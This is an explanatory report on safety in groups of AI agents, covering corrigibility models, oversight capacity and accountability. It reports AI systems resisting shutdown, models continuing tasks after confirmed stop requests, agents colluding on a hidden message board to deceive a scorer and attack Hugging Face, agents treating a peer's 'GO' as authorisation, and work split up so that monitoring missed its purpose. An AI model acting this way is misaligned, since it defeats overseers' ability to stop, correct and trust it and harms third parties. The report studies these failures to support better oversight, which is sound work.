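If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 the average result is −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the user agrees. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. An assistant that shares the user's aim will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

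If the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had, the user could make every decision correctly, and the expected value would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. But in some of their examples, telling the person more, or letting the agent send a slightly richer message, makes the agent defer less.

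This model includes only one agent and one person, so it does not resolve the group problem. But it gives reason to think the problem is harder than it appears in Agrawal and colleagues' game. The marketing manager in that game knows what both campaigns are worth, while a person overseeing a real group may know far less than its members do.

### Rewarding deference directly

All of these models derive deference from what the agent expects to gain by it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards the agent for deferring, whatever it expects to gain. The agent has five separate rewards, in order of priority:

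1. waiting for approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task well

The weights on the rewards are far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, both multiplied by a weight of 43. Waiting then has an advantage of 86 points. If all the other rewards together can favour acting by at most 85 points, the agent will always wait. This requires a limit on the task reward, since an unlimited one could outweigh the advantage of waiting.

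An agent could accept shutdown while a sub-agent it had created carried on with the task. Nayebi therefore defines an agent as corrigible only if every agent it creates allows shutdown, leaves the off switch alone and creates only agents that do the same. Nayebi achieves this by having each new agent inherit the five rewards unchanged.

If someone alters an agent's values, no general procedure can determine whether the agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by imagining an agent that does something catastrophic if a certain computer program finishes and does nothing otherwise. Predicting the agent's behaviour would require knowing whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can determine for every program. However, checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

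Inheritance alone doesn't solve the group problem, because each advertising agent was corrigible on its own, yet both launched. Nayebi's top-priority reward might solve it, because that reward depends only on the agent's own move. In the advertising game, launching is worth at most 0.08 more than waiting, so a bonus of 0.1 for waiting would make both agents wait, whatever each expected the other to do. Nayebi does not analyse games between separate agents, and this solution works only if every agent in the group has the bonus. An agent that always waits also needs a person to approve everything it does.

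The guarantee is weaker for agents that learn their rewards imperfectly. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that such an agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but one factor in this limit grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the factor is about 170 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000 steps. On a long task, the guarantee is informative only if the learning errors are extremely small.

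### What this means for language models

Equilibrium results describe agents that have definite beliefs and maximise their expected reward, and it is unclear how well this describes trained language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also explained how to comply, the three models they tested stopped resisting altogether.

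In the game's terms, clearer instructions may have changed what the models believed the person wanted. But the theory can't predict how much a change in wording will matter. Thorstad also points out that the task involved no significant harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about shutdown when the stakes are high.

A later experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), tests some of the game's assumptions more directly. It inserted shutdown requests into records of partly finished programming and command-line work and asked seven models to continue. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.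 In earlier Terminal-Bench runs without signatures or a designated operator, Qwen failed to comply with 47.5 per cent of requests and Claude Fable 5 with 23 per cent. When Claude Fable 5 could check signatures, its rate on that benchmark was 0 per cent.

This partly fits the theory, because an agent learns little about what its principal wants from a shutdown request whose source it doesn't know. Other results fit less well. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models explained that they wanted to finish the task first. An agent in the off-switch game would do this only if it thought the person was mistaken or did not fully share the person's aim. In about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, the models gave no reason.

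The fund therefore can't use the equilibrium results to estimate how often its agents would ignore an order to stop. The results do show that testing each agent alone is not enough, since the advertising agents would each pass such a test and still launch together. Researchers have observed real groups misbehaving, but those observations don't show whether this game's mechanism was responsible.

Biyani and colleagues' method could help test this. Researchers could add messages from other agents to the recorded work, telling the model either that the others have stopped or that they are carrying on. They could also vary whether the agents' tasks affect each other. If the game describes language models well, a model told that the others are carrying on should be less likely to stop when the tasks interact as the campaigns do, but the messages should make no difference when each task's value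 doesn't depend on the others.

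## Whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group

Besides willingness to be switched off, a group can lack other good properties that every member has. Suppose the fund's news agent finds a leaked document showing that a company's profit will fall, and passes on the figure without its source. The modelling agent puts the figure into the valuation, and a third agent writes a report that recommends selling the shares. Each agent has done roughly what the fund asked, but selling on that basis could be illegal insider trading. A single agent doing all three jobs would have had a better chance of seeing the problem, because it would have both read the leaked document and written the recommendation.

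Developers mostly train and test models for good conduct one at a time. The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that well-behaved models do not keep each other well behaved in a group, so groups may need separate testing. The results depend heavily on the model and on how the group makes decisions.

### An AI consultancy and a software team

The most direct comparison comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 jobs both to single agents and to "AI organisations", in which agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. Both ran on the same model, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the main experiment.

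Ten of the jobs were for a consultancy, whose clients wanted plans to increase lending profits, shrink a company or sell more painkillers. Each job resembled a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The lending job, for example, resembled the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle allegations that it charged minority borrowers more. The organisations had managers, specialists such as cost analysts, and interns who did single tasks such as web searches. These agents emailed each other, and a communication director wrote the final proposal.

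Seven AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7. The business score covered criteria such as how specific the advice was and how much value it would create. The ethics score used eight criteria from the principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, including privacy and non-discrimination. The ethics score therefore measures whether Claude keeps to Anthropic's standards, which is a narrower question than whether a proposal is ethical.

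In the other two jobs, a project manager divided a programming task among coding agents, which had to approve each other's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views. Shen and colleagues had made false articles more popular on average. The other program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues didn't need graders for these jobs, because they could run the programs and measure the views, false articles, costs and missed cases.

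The table shows the organisations' average score minus the single agents', with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

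With Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics in all three settings, and the gaps were very large in the consultancy setting. In the lending job, one agent working alone refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. One organisation recommended concentrating on areas where households earn less than $45,000 and keeping records that would help the bank defend this approach to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

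With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings. In the third, the news job, single agents and organisations became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Better training of individual models can therefore fix the problem in some kinds of work but not others.

OpenAI's models did not show a consistent gap between working alone and working in an organisation. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its organisations less effective. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that in some realistic cases a model keeps to its developer's standards when working alone but not in an organisation.

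### Other explanations for the gap

Refusals account for about 22 per cent of the gap in the consultancy results. They widened it because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns nearly full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the 7-point scale.

The AI graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them. The raters were asked to judge what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, regardless of how politely it was phrased. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organisations' 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists, but a difference this large is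 hard to attribute to the AI graders' preference for cautious wording.

Extra computation is harder to rule out. Shen and colleagues asked the single consultancy agent to simulate deliberations among an organisation's roles, which they listed for it, and they gave the single programming agent more rounds of work. They do not report a comparison in which the single agents and the groups used the same number of tokens. This matters because the jobs involved a conflict between profit and ethics, so any system that searches harder for profit is likely to find more harmful ways of making it.

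The Opus 4.5 results suggest that computation is not the whole explanation, since organisations of Opus 4.5 agents also used many agents and still scored almost as well on ethics as single agents in two settings. The best test would be to give a single Opus 4.1 agent an organisation's full token budget. If its proposals became as harmful as the organisation's, the cause would be the extra computation rather than the division of work.

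### How a concern gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and concluded that dividing the work narrowed what each agent thought about. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that prepared financial projections or searched the web did only those tasks. Other specialists then made the plan more detailed and more profitable without any agent having to judge it as a whole.

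Concerns that did arise often did not reach the final proposal. Agents working on their own parts ignored emails about ethics and later stopped writing to the agents that sent them. So an agent that refused to take part removed itself from the discussion, and the communication director heard only from those still working. Some agents responded to a harmful idea by adding a warning but left the idea in the proposal.

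One news program shows that a group of agents can cause harm with little bad intent. One agent wrote in the documentation that the program aimed to limit misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. The client had asked for less than 5 per cent of recommended articles to be false, but 88 per cent were, compared with 20 per cent when a single agent did the same job. The ranking looks more like a bug than a decision to mislead readers, and a competent reviewer would have caught it. But the reviewing agents tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

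People can also exploit this weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude. Anthropic's monitoring failed because no single task revealed the campaign's purpose.

An organisation's structure seems to matter less than its members' instructions. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some without managers, and these differences had only small effects. In some consultancies, some agents had instructions to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in business, so the well-behaved majority did not restrain them.

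### Six agents with email accounts

Shen and colleagues' organisations each existed for only one job, with fixed roles and no contact with outsiders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use. In February 2026 they set up six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and command-line access, and could rewrite its own instructions. The agents used email and the chat service Discord to talk to their owners, to other people and in some cases to each other. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave.

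The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, damaged systems and reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Most of these failures need only one agent and one person. In the first case study, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it and approved a drastic alternative, it reset its email account and lost access to its mail. No other agent was involved, so the case provides no evidence about groups.

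Two of the reported failures do depend on interaction, since agents passed unsafe practices to one another and shared libellous claims. But Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures could happen, not to measure how often they do. They did not compare these agents with similar agents that had no contact with others, so we can't tell from the study whether contact made misconduct more common. People also started most of the agents' activity, and the researchers let strangers message the agents, against the software's advice.

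The agents in this study rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work autonomously. OpenAI's agents behaved very differently a few months later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for each other on a software service they shared.

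The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

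The agents wanted to pass their test, but many had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, so they began a large joint effort to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

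The agents specialised, assigned each other work and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing a plan. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues followed 30 randomly chosen agents, and 9 of them had received work that originated with that agent. Together, the agents reached several goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time.

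OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff found agents using such a board after a security alert on 27 June but decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

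### "Peers doing it"

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and joined anyway. Anderson quotes one that reasoned it should continue because of "peers doing it". Another wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused because it thought this would cause real harm. A different agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no more right to approve the attack than it did.

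This case is troubling because the agent's own judgement was sound until another agent replied. An instruction from a peer looks much like one from a principal when both arrive as text, and OpenAI's subagent training may have made its agents more willing to follow both kinds. OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, and it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

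It is less clear how much of the attack peer influence explains. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined. Taken alone, that figure suggests an almost irresistible influence, but there are three reasons to read it more cautiously:

- The 533 agents were not typical. OpenAI had started tens of thousands, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.
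- Nearly all the agents ran on one model and had the same problem. They might have made the same choice after seeing the same opportunity, whatever their peers did.
- Peers were not the main reason the agents gave. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, reports that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

The messages clearly spread the means of attack, since hundreds of agents joined within hours of one agent sharing a method that worked. They may also have weakened the agents' principles, but finding out would take an experiment. Researchers could take an agent that has just found the method and show it a board where peers are using it, a board where peers object, or no board at all. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues which found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit, but he suspects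 realistic spread is hard to simulate.

Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the others to object, another rejected the idea. Anderson wrote in August that he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group. But OpenAI's account, published the same day, shows that a few took destructive action to try to prevent a transfer of private data. OpenAI does not describe any agent alerting a person.

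The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour, because OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work and was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning on these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These figures come from the company responsible, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

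Wijk and colleagues' account is more independent but has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates the account covered, and the researchers and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions it would answer. The records were also so long that the three researchers left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so the account may be too charitable. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details than it had published, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

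### When a group is an agent

Anderson describes the incident in two ways. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. The second description makes sense only if a group can be an agent.

The philosopher Christian List argues that some groups can be agents. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (*Q&A*, 2026), he says an agent must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet all three conditions because it has records, objectives and staff who carry out its decisions. A crowd moving through a square does not meet them, even though it may form patterns that nobody in it planned.

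List's conditions don't specify how to tell whether a particular group has goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose counting a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its members' circumstances. They also require the group's behaviour to respond to such changes, because otherwise a rock would count as an agent that is content with everything.

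Their example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit from the result is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues then changed some citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax on pollution might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a formula of the same form. The table compares the errors with those from simply assuming that pollution would not change.

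| How a country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Voting with charges that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median citizen's choice | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent removes about 95 per cent of the prediction error under the first rule and about 89 per cent under the second. Under the third, it makes the prediction worse, because the result depends on which citizen the country happens to pick. The citizens have preferences under every rule, so whether their country behaves like an agent depends on how the rule combines those preferences.

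OpenAI's agents arguably met List's three conditions. The message board held a shared picture of their situation, most of their work served the goal of deceiving the scorer, and the group could act on that goal. The group also outlasted its members' individual efforts, because the agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with more time left, which took over and expanded the work. But agents also overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, so the group was at best a disorganised agent.

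Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires more than a shared goal, because a shared goal does not distinguish one collective agent from 1,200 separate agents that each want to pass a test. The useful cases are those where an agent's own interest conflicted with the group's. Several agents ran experiments that could ruin their own result but would help the others learn about the scorer, which fits the idea of a collective agent. However, recruiters chose agents with little time left and told some of them that they had no score left to lose, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew its own version shortly before finishing, because it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10 per cent.

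The group was therefore probably somewhere between a crowd and a company. This distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. Better training or removing the worst agents should help if the misconduct comes from individuals, but if it comes from the group, replacements may take up the same work from the same notes, as they did on the message board.

### Groups that catch their members' mistakes

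Groups can also do better than their members. List mentions a 1990s study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller combined students' answers to multiple-choice exams. An imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer did far better than the average real one. Condorcet's theorem explains this result, and it should apply to ethical judgements too if members usually judge correctly and make different mistakes. Checks by an orchestrator or by peers also reduced factual errors in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but only modestly.

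The difference between these groups and Shen and colleagues' consultancies may lie largely in how each handles objections. Suppose five agents independently examine a proposal, and each objects 30 per cent of the time if it is harmful and 5 per cent of the time if it is harmless.

| What stops the proposal | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmless proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objection | 83% | 23% |
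| Three or more objections | 16% | 0.1% |
| Only objections from all five | 0.2% | Almost none |

A single agent with the same judgement would stop 30 per cent of harmful proposals, so the same five agents can be much safer or much more dangerous than one, depending on the rule. The consultancies came close to the rule in the last row, because agents that objected dropped out and the rest finished the job. The rule in the first row has the drawback of blocking almost a quarter of the harmless proposals. Its advantage shrinks if the agents are copies of one model. If they always object to the same proposals, every rule stops 30 per cent of the harmful ones.

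Giving agents a right to object does little good if they don't have time to use it. OpenAI's agents could veto each other's plans, but one of them announced a risky step, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

The five-agent example also assumes that each agent sees the whole proposal, but an agent that sees only a spreadsheet may have nothing to object to. In the case of the leaked document, the fund could require every agent to include the source of any figure it passes on. The modelling agent and the report-writing agent would then both know that the profit figure came from a leak, and either could stop the recommendation.

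## Supervising many agents and assigning responsibility

If none of the fund's agents stops a recommendation based on a leaked document, the analyst who supervises them is the last person who can. The analyst has to notice the problem among everything the agents write and be able to stop them in time. How hard this is depends on how the fund arranges its agents, how many it runs and whether they deal with agents from other organisations. If the analyst fails, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

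### Channels and summaries

A group of n peer agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible communication channels, one for each pair. If one of the n agents is an orchestrator and every message has to go through it, there are only n − 1.

| Agents, including any orchestrator | Channels through an orchestrator | Channels among peers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 50 | 49 | 1,225 |

An analyst could plausibly watch either arrangement with five agents. With 50, the peers have 25 times as many channels as the other arrangement, and an important conversation could happen in any of them.

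The count also leaves out influence that agents exert without sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

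A single reporting line makes it easier to intervene. The analyst can tell the orchestrator to stop, and it can pass the order on to the other 49 agents. If the agents are peers, the analyst has to reach all 50 or cut off something they all need, such as their access to the fund's systems. Cutting off access works even if the agents ignore orders.

But the analyst then sees mostly what the orchestrator reports. Suppose 49 agents each write 1,000 words. Reading everything at a typical speed of 238 words a minute would take almost three and a half hours. A 500-word summary takes two minutes to read but leaves out about 99 per cent of the text, which could easily include the origin of the leaked profit figure. Spot checks help only a little. If one report contains the problem and the analyst reads five at random, the chance of finding it is about 10 per cent.

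Reid and colleagues suggest that agents hand over work on a standard form that people can read, with fields for the sender, receiver, task and relevant context. If agents also have to give the source of each figure, ordinary software can flag any figure without a source. The analyst would then no longer rely on the orchestrator to decide which problems to mention.

### How many agents one person can supervise

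There is little direct evidence on this. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurement in *ParallelPilot*. They gave 16 developers two programming projects, each with six small jobs and a 20-minute limit. The developers could run several agents at once. For one project, they also had the ParallelPilot tool, which shows which jobs depend on each other and which agents are waiting for input.

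| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "I felt in control" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The tool helped developers keep up with more agents and finish more work. The last two differences are not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the tool helped developers control what the agents did. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

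The developers chose how many agents to run, and most were fairly new to running several, so these numbers are not an upper limit on how many agents a person can supervise. Long and colleagues also interviewed 14 developers with more experience, and the most common number among them was three agents at once. One described giving small, isolated jobs to 20 agents.

More importantly, the developers did not have to review the agents' code, so the experiment did not test whether they would catch mistakes. Long and colleagues cite evidence that gives reason to doubt they would. In the measurements they cite, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3, so a single agent writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read. They also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Even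 when a monitor warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

A better experiment would assign people one, three or ten agents, plant errors in the agents' work and count how many each person catches. Until someone runs it, the fund shouldn't assume that an analyst who can keep ten agents busy can also check what they produce.

### What approval checkpoints cost

A checkpoint makes an agent wait until a person approves its next action. This guarantees a chance to intervene, but it can leave agents waiting for long periods when one person supervises many of them. Suppose each agent needs approval after every ten minutes of work and the analyst takes two minutes over each request. The analyst can handle 30 requests an hour, enough for five agents. With fifty agents, each would get an approval every 100 minutes and spend 90 of those minutes waiting.

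The fund could hire nine more analysts or tell its one analyst to decide faster, but faster decisions may defeat the purpose of review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire as requests accumulate, so a system that requests review of everything can be less safe than one that requests it selectively.

Suppose the agents propose 200 actions in a day, six of them harmful. The analyst catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions when reviewing 20 actions, but only 40 per cent when reviewing 200. If a filter picks out the 20 riskiest actions and these include five of the harmful ones, the analyst stops 4.5 on average. Reviewing all 200 stops only 2.4 and takes far longer. This advantage depends on the filter. If the filter included only two of the six, the analyst would stop 1.8 on average, and it would be better to review everything.

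Evidence from software development suggests that the fatigue is real. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid less attention the longer they used an agent, approved familiar prompts almost automatically, and sometimes skipped reviewing the agent's work when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often automatic approval causes no harm.

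Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The fund's analyst should therefore be able to forbid an aim, such as contacting a company's staff, and not just reject a particular email.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that several sources now favour graduated autonomy, where oversight depends on a task's length and stakes. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest automatic rules for reversible, low-risk actions and human review for irreversible or unusual ones. They also propose limiting each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

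For the fund, this would mean letting agents read public filings freely but requiring approval to buy shares. If only one action in ten needed approval, 50 agents would make about 30 requests an hour, just within one analyst's capacity. A series of low-risk actions can still add up to a harmful one, as with the leaked document. Before approving a purchase, the analyst should therefore check where the supporting figures came from as well as the purchase itself.

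The fund also needs to know whether its checkpoints work. A low rejection rate could mean that the agents are good or that the analyst isn't paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, agents have more autonomy in practice than the fund's policy allows. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals that the system blocks before they can do harm. If the analyst catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 70 and 97 per cent. The fund should run this test during a normal working day, because a rested analyst with few requests would catch more.

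### When other organisations are involved

So far the fund has controlled every agent. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, and argue that with each step away from a single owner, the owner can apply fewer of the necessary controls. The table gives one failure and one control from each tier.

| Tier | Example of a failure | Available control | Who can apply it |
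|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | Sub-agents keep running after their orchestrator stops | A shutdown signal that passes to every sub-agent | The organisation |
| Federated: several organisations follow shared rules | Nobody can join up the records of what happened | A shared log with signed entries | The participants together, or the platform they use |
| Open: no central authority | One agent poses as many | An identity system that ties agents to people | Whoever builds the public infrastructure |

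In the singular tier, an analyst who stops the fund's orchestrator may not realise that its sub-agents are still running. The fund can make the orchestrator pass the shutdown signal on to them, and can give each one a time limit in case the signal fails. Whether agents comply with the signal is a separate problem, which the off-switch game models.

Closer monitoring in this tier also has a drawback. Reid and colleagues, like Anderson, warn that agents may learn to hide what they do, in this case by communicating in ways people can't read. They recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of training, but a developer that does this gives up an obvious way of improving its agents' behaviour.

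In the federated tier, the fund's news agent might buy data from a supplier's agent under a common agreement. If the data is wrong, the fund and the supplier each have a log of their own agent's actions, but the two logs may not combine into one consistent account. A shared log in which each side signs its entries makes later tampering detectable, but it doesn't prove that the entries were true when signed. The agreement can also require a person to review large purchases, which Reid and colleagues say slows the system and makes it harder to scale. Without such a review, the fund may have to undo a bad purchase through a dispute process that is far slower than the agents.

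In an open environment, the supplier could be anyone, and its agent's excellent ratings might come from hundreds of agents secretly run by the same person. Security researchers examining Moltbook, a social network for agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one person for every 88 agents. Owning many agents isn't fraud, but it means that the number of agents recommending a supplier is almost no evidence of the supplier's quality. Tying each agent to a verified person would help, but identity checks are hard to do at scale, and the fund can't impose them on the internet.

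Acting alone, the fund can restrict its agents to a narrow task with few permissions. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that this makes agents less flexible and less generally useful. They also warn that organisations can misjudge their tier. For example, a fund that answers clients' questions through an agent may think it governs the whole system, but a client could be using an agent too.

### The Accountability Horizon

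Even when good records show which agent did what, it can remain unclear who is responsible. Harm can result from several actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues note that in such cases, only the participants as a group can be said to have caused it. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that in some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four basic requirements.

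The theorem depends on a measure called compound autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is

1 − I(B_a; B_h) / H(B_a),

where B_a and B_h are the agent's and the supervisor's beliefs, I is their mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the agent's beliefs. It is the share of that uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the supervisor believes. If the modelling agent has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, its compound autonomy is 0.72.

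Tibebu and Shemtaga require that any division of responsibility for an outcome satisfy four conditions:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they knew and did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

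The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, the filings agent might send figures to the modelling agent, which sends a valuation to the analyst, whose corrections go back to the filings agent. Let k be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop with a person. The four conditions supposedly can't all hold if

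Λ > 1 − 1/k.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. The proof takes three steps:

1. Some outcomes arise only from the loop, so by attributability only its members can be responsible for them.
2. Each member's forecast depends on an AI agent that is partly unpredictable. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no share can be larger than that.
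3. The shares therefore add up to at most k(1 − Λ). Above the threshold this is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

If every AI agent in the fund's loop has a compound autonomy of 0.72, the shares of responsibility add up to at most 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, so at least 16 per cent belongs to nobody. If the analyst received the valuation but sent nothing back, there would be no loop and the theorem would not apply.

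### Problems with the theorem

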